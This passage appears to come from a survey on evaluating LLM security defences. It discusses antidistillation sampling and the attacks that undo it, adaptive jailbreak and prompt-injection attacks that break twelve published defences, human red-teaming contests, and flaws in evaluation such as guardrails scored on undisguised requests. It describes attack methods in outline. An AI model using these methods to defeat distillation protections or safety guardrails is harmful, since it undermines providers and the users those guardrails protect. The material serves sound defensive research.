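Their test case is antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. ADS raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

The defender does not know which student the attacker will train, so ADS uses a small stand-in, the proxy. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $g$ the gradient of its loss on some task, such as maths problems. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ makes the proxy worse at maths. For every possible next token $v$ after the text $x$, ADS compares the two versions:

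$$\hat\Delta(v)=\frac{\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P+\epsilon g)-\log p(v\mid x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$

If the worsened version gives a token a higher probability, training on that token would tend to push a student in the same harmful direction. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(v\mid x;\theta_T)+\lambda\hat\Delta(v)\Big).$$

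The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose $\tau$ is 1, the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the added term is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second token's probability rises to 52%. If the teacher had given them 99% and 1%, the second token's probability would rise only to 1.6%. ADS therefore has the most influence where the teacher's probabilities are close together.

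Savani and colleagues reported that a teacher could keep 70% accuracy while a student trained on its replies became less accurate than before distillation. Raising the temperature harmed the student this much only when the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%. Their paper describes the threat model in a single clause, as a student trained on a teacher's data. It sets no limit on queries and does not describe the API.

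### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

Libon and colleagues propose specifying three things, written $(Q, D, P)$, with every claim about such a defence. The query budget $Q$ is the total number of requests the attacker can make. The data budget $D$ is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile $P$ describes what the attacker can send, what the provider does to the reply, and what the attacker receives. They separate $Q$ from $D$ because good new prompts are hard to produce, while resending an old one only uses another request. They don't count work on the attacker's own computers, since the provider cannot limit it.

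The access that APIs give users varies between companies and changes over time. Some APIs return token probabilities, some replace the model's reasoning with a summary, and some let the user write the first words of the reply (prefilling). DeepSeek offers prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Libon and colleagues tested ADS with the original models, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. They used 5,231 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and focused on five strengths of ADS that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. At the strongest of these, the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

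| What the attacker does | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Sends each prompt once and trains on the raw replies | Accuracy falls by about 40% at the strongest setting |
| Also deletes repeated passages | Accuracy stays above its level before distillation at all five settings |
| Also makes at least twice as many queries as there are prompts | Almost full recovery at the three weakest settings |
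| Also prefills one token, with up to four times as many queries as prompts | Almost full recovery at all five settings |

"Recovery" is measured relative to a student trained on ordinary replies. ADS often produces long runs of repeated nonsense, which an attacker can delete without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. The original evaluation therefore overstated the protection even against the attacker assumed in that evaluation. With more queries, the loss can shrink from about 40% to a few percent. Prefilling added about five percentage points at every query budget, because fixing the first token makes the teacher more certain about later ones, so ADS can change them less.

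Libon and colleagues suggest a way to justify the choice of $Q$. ADS also gives honest users more wrong answers, and they will ask again when they get one, so an attacker should be allowed at least as many tries. If the teacher were 70% accurate on every question, an honest user would need 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 tries on average. At the same overall accuracy, the average is higher if some questions are harder. For example, a teacher that always answers half the questions correctly and gets the others right 40% of the time is also 70% accurate, but the average is (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75 tries. Libon and colleagues interpolated from the budgets they had tested and estimated that, with a budget set this way, the student recovered almost fully at the stronger settings.

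The attacker in these tests repeated a prompt when the answer was wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. Deleting repetitions works without it. GSM8K supplies the answers, but an attacker who writes new prompts may not have them. The triple $(Q, D, P)$ does not record whether the attacker has the answers, so a complete threat model needs at least one more entry.

### What the attacker does with the replies

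An attacker may also keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. They used ADS at strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student ended up almost as accurate as one trained on unaltered replies, and more accurate than reinforcement learning alone would have made it. The damage to the student lasted only at the highest strength, which left the teacher of little use. The student had only half a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

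Attackers can also choose which replies to learn from. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the student can give more weight to the replies that help it most, without making any new queries. The threat model limits both how far the defended teacher may depart from the original and how far the attacker may shift weight between replies. Against leading defences, reweighting made students roughly 50% more accurate than ordinary training did. It also narrowed the apparent advantage of defences that need a lot of computation over one that needs little.

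At least one earlier evaluation tested active attackers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) included one who paraphrased the replies before training, which made distillation even less effective, and another who gave more weight to informative steps. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of defences, states that its attacker is naive and calls the results a lower bound on the defences' effectiveness, but results from any attack give an upper bound. Readers can correct this mistake because the paper describes the attacker.

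### Twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, so that the model acts against the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated 12 defences against these attacks. It reported attack success rates above 90% against most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

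They blamed the common habits of reusing a fixed list of old attack prompts and running general-purpose attacks with little computing power. Their own attacks adapted to each defence and used gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human attackers. They checked every success by hand because automated attackers sometimes raised their score without achieving the goal.

The table gives success rates for prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

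| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. Anyone who tested a defence only on that model with that attack would have reported perfect security, even if the defence did nothing. The 47% for Spotlighting may reflect some protection, but Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini.

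"Adaptive attack" is too vague a description because it doesn't specify how much the attacker knows about the defence. MELON, for example, uses a second run with a prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code.

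Defences with low attack success rates can also greatly reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. The study left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios, although such agents can handle fewer kinds of task. The results therefore do not show that every defence against prompt injection fails.

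### Human attackers as a measuring instrument

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote their own text, watched the agent respond and tried again. A program decided whether the agent had been tricked, and human judges settled appeals. Competitors and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. In each of these, at least one competitor succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

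This comparison favours people because it pools everyone who took part, while the search had only one run per scenario. If 300 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

The share of successful submissions can be a misleading measure of a defence's strength. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON, compared with 11.1% in the same scenario without it, yet people found 69 successful injections against MELON across all the models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks text cannot make an attack stronger, so the two groups of submissions must have differed in quality.

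When a person devises a successful attack, the organisers can fairly easily record it by saving the text with the model version and settings. Others can then rerun it for as long as the model remains available. The saved texts can confirm that the original defence was broken, but they are another fixed list of attacks and so a poor test of the next defence.

To allow comparisons between defences, the organisers would also have to report how many people took part, how experienced they were, what they knew about the defence, what feedback they saw, how long they spent and how often they failed. Participants in this contest did not know whether a defence was present, although Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details. Randomly assigning people to defended and undefended versions of the same task would help separate the effect of the defence from differences in skill.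 A graph of success against the number of queries, which Nasr and colleagues provide, is also more useful than a single success rate. Even then, a query that a person has thought about for ten minutes is hard to compare with one of hundreds from a program. Attacks by AI agents are easier to repeat, but they may miss weaknesses that a person would find.

### The debate over measurable objectives

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that success is much vaguer for language models. Even people have trouble judging whether dangerous instructions would work. A harmful output also doesn't always reveal a weakness, since the model may be repeating text that the user supplied. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second research group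 may unknowingly test a different system.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached similar conclusions independently. They add that the old sanity check of removing the limit on changes to the input no longer works, because automated attacks on language models could fail even without that limit. They also criticise benchmarks that combine different kinds of harm in one score. If a benchmark counts copyright violations, for instance, a model whose developer never tried to prevent copying will appear less robust to attack.

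Schwinn and colleagues want more research on narrow problems, using shared public rankings and models that anyone can download. For example, researchers might test only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. They might also train a model to reveal a password only after a particular hidden input. They would then know that a successful input exists and could measure whether an attack finds it, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for images.

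They also set out the main objection, that narrow objectives may miss real harm. A real-world attacker faces a system of filters and monitoring, and may find a weakness that testing the model alone would never reveal. For example, people have used simple rewordings to get past the safeguards of leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had missed.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes replies altered by ADS in which the final answer was right but the reasoning mixed languages and contained meaningless fragments. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would record no loss, although the reasoning would be useless to a customer who needed it.

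Rando and colleagues answer that researchers who cannot make progress on well-defined problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones. That is a good reason to study narrow problems, but not to treat success on them as security. Prompt injection partly avoids the choice between well-defined problems and realistic ones, because a program can often check whether an agent sent an email it should not have sent, and the harm is real. But a measurable goal does not remove the need for a complete threat model. Accuracy on GSM8K is as easy to measure as accuracy on images, yet the conclusion about ADS still depended on the attacker's access.

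Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that few outsiders would re-evaluate language-model defences, because attacks were slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences only eight months later, but most of Nasr's team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the cost may still deter academic groups.

### What an evaluation grants to the defence

An evaluation can unfairly favour a defence by withholding knowledge from the attacker or by giving the defence something it would not have in use. For example, researchers often use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same judge to filter its replies. The defence would then get a perfect score by definition, even if it let through harmful replies that the judge missed.

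Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found a less obvious case. A guardrail is a separate model that checks each prompt and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. If it lets a prompt through, the main model may still refuse to answer. Published results usually add blocks and refusals together, but evaluators can easily count them separately because a blocked prompt never reaches the main model. The table shows the results for WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two models, with 100 harmful prompts in each test.

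| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The setup in the last row cannot occur in real use, because a deployed guardrail receives only the disguised version. Evaluators have the original because the benchmark stores it. Giving the original to the same guardrail reduced the same attack's success rate to 1%, from between 25% and 48%.

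The largest difference involved ECSO, a defence that checks the model's reply to a prompt containing an image and may write a new reply. ECSO appeared to lower attack success by 63 percentage points when it had access to the original request, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points when it had only the disguised request. Zhang and colleagues had collected the two results on different days, so they repeated four of their comparisons with both versions in the same run and still found gaps of 23 to 49 points.

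The original request made no significant difference when ECSO checked for harm, though they had expected it to help there. The effect came mainly from the stage that writes the new reply, where the model received the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the evaluation was no longer testing the attack. The original request did not help a third defence, SemanticSmooth, because it used that text only to choose among replies already generated from paraphrases of the disguised prompt.

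Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to ECSO's released code, which stores the prompt in a single field and so cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Even careful evaluators could repeat the error by using the code as written. The researchers found related hazards in other code, but no other published result inflated by this error.

A system whose guardrail has a 0% share can still be safe, because the main model may refuse every harmful request by itself. The guardrail's lack of contribution matters when the main model is less cautious. On Pixtral 12B, requests sent as images succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with one that could read images. A company that had seen only combined scores from a more cautious model could easily have bought one of the ineffective text-only guardrails.

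Some papers state their assumptions openly. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) changes the style of a model's replies to make them less useful for distillation, using a secret key to choose one of four styles for each request. It does this only for users whom a detector has marked as malicious. The paper assumes that such a detector exists and does not study its accuracy, so readers have to work out the effect of its errors themselves. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are distilling the model, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and 99 honest users, so just over half of the users who received altered replies would be honest, and ten attackers would still receive the original replies.
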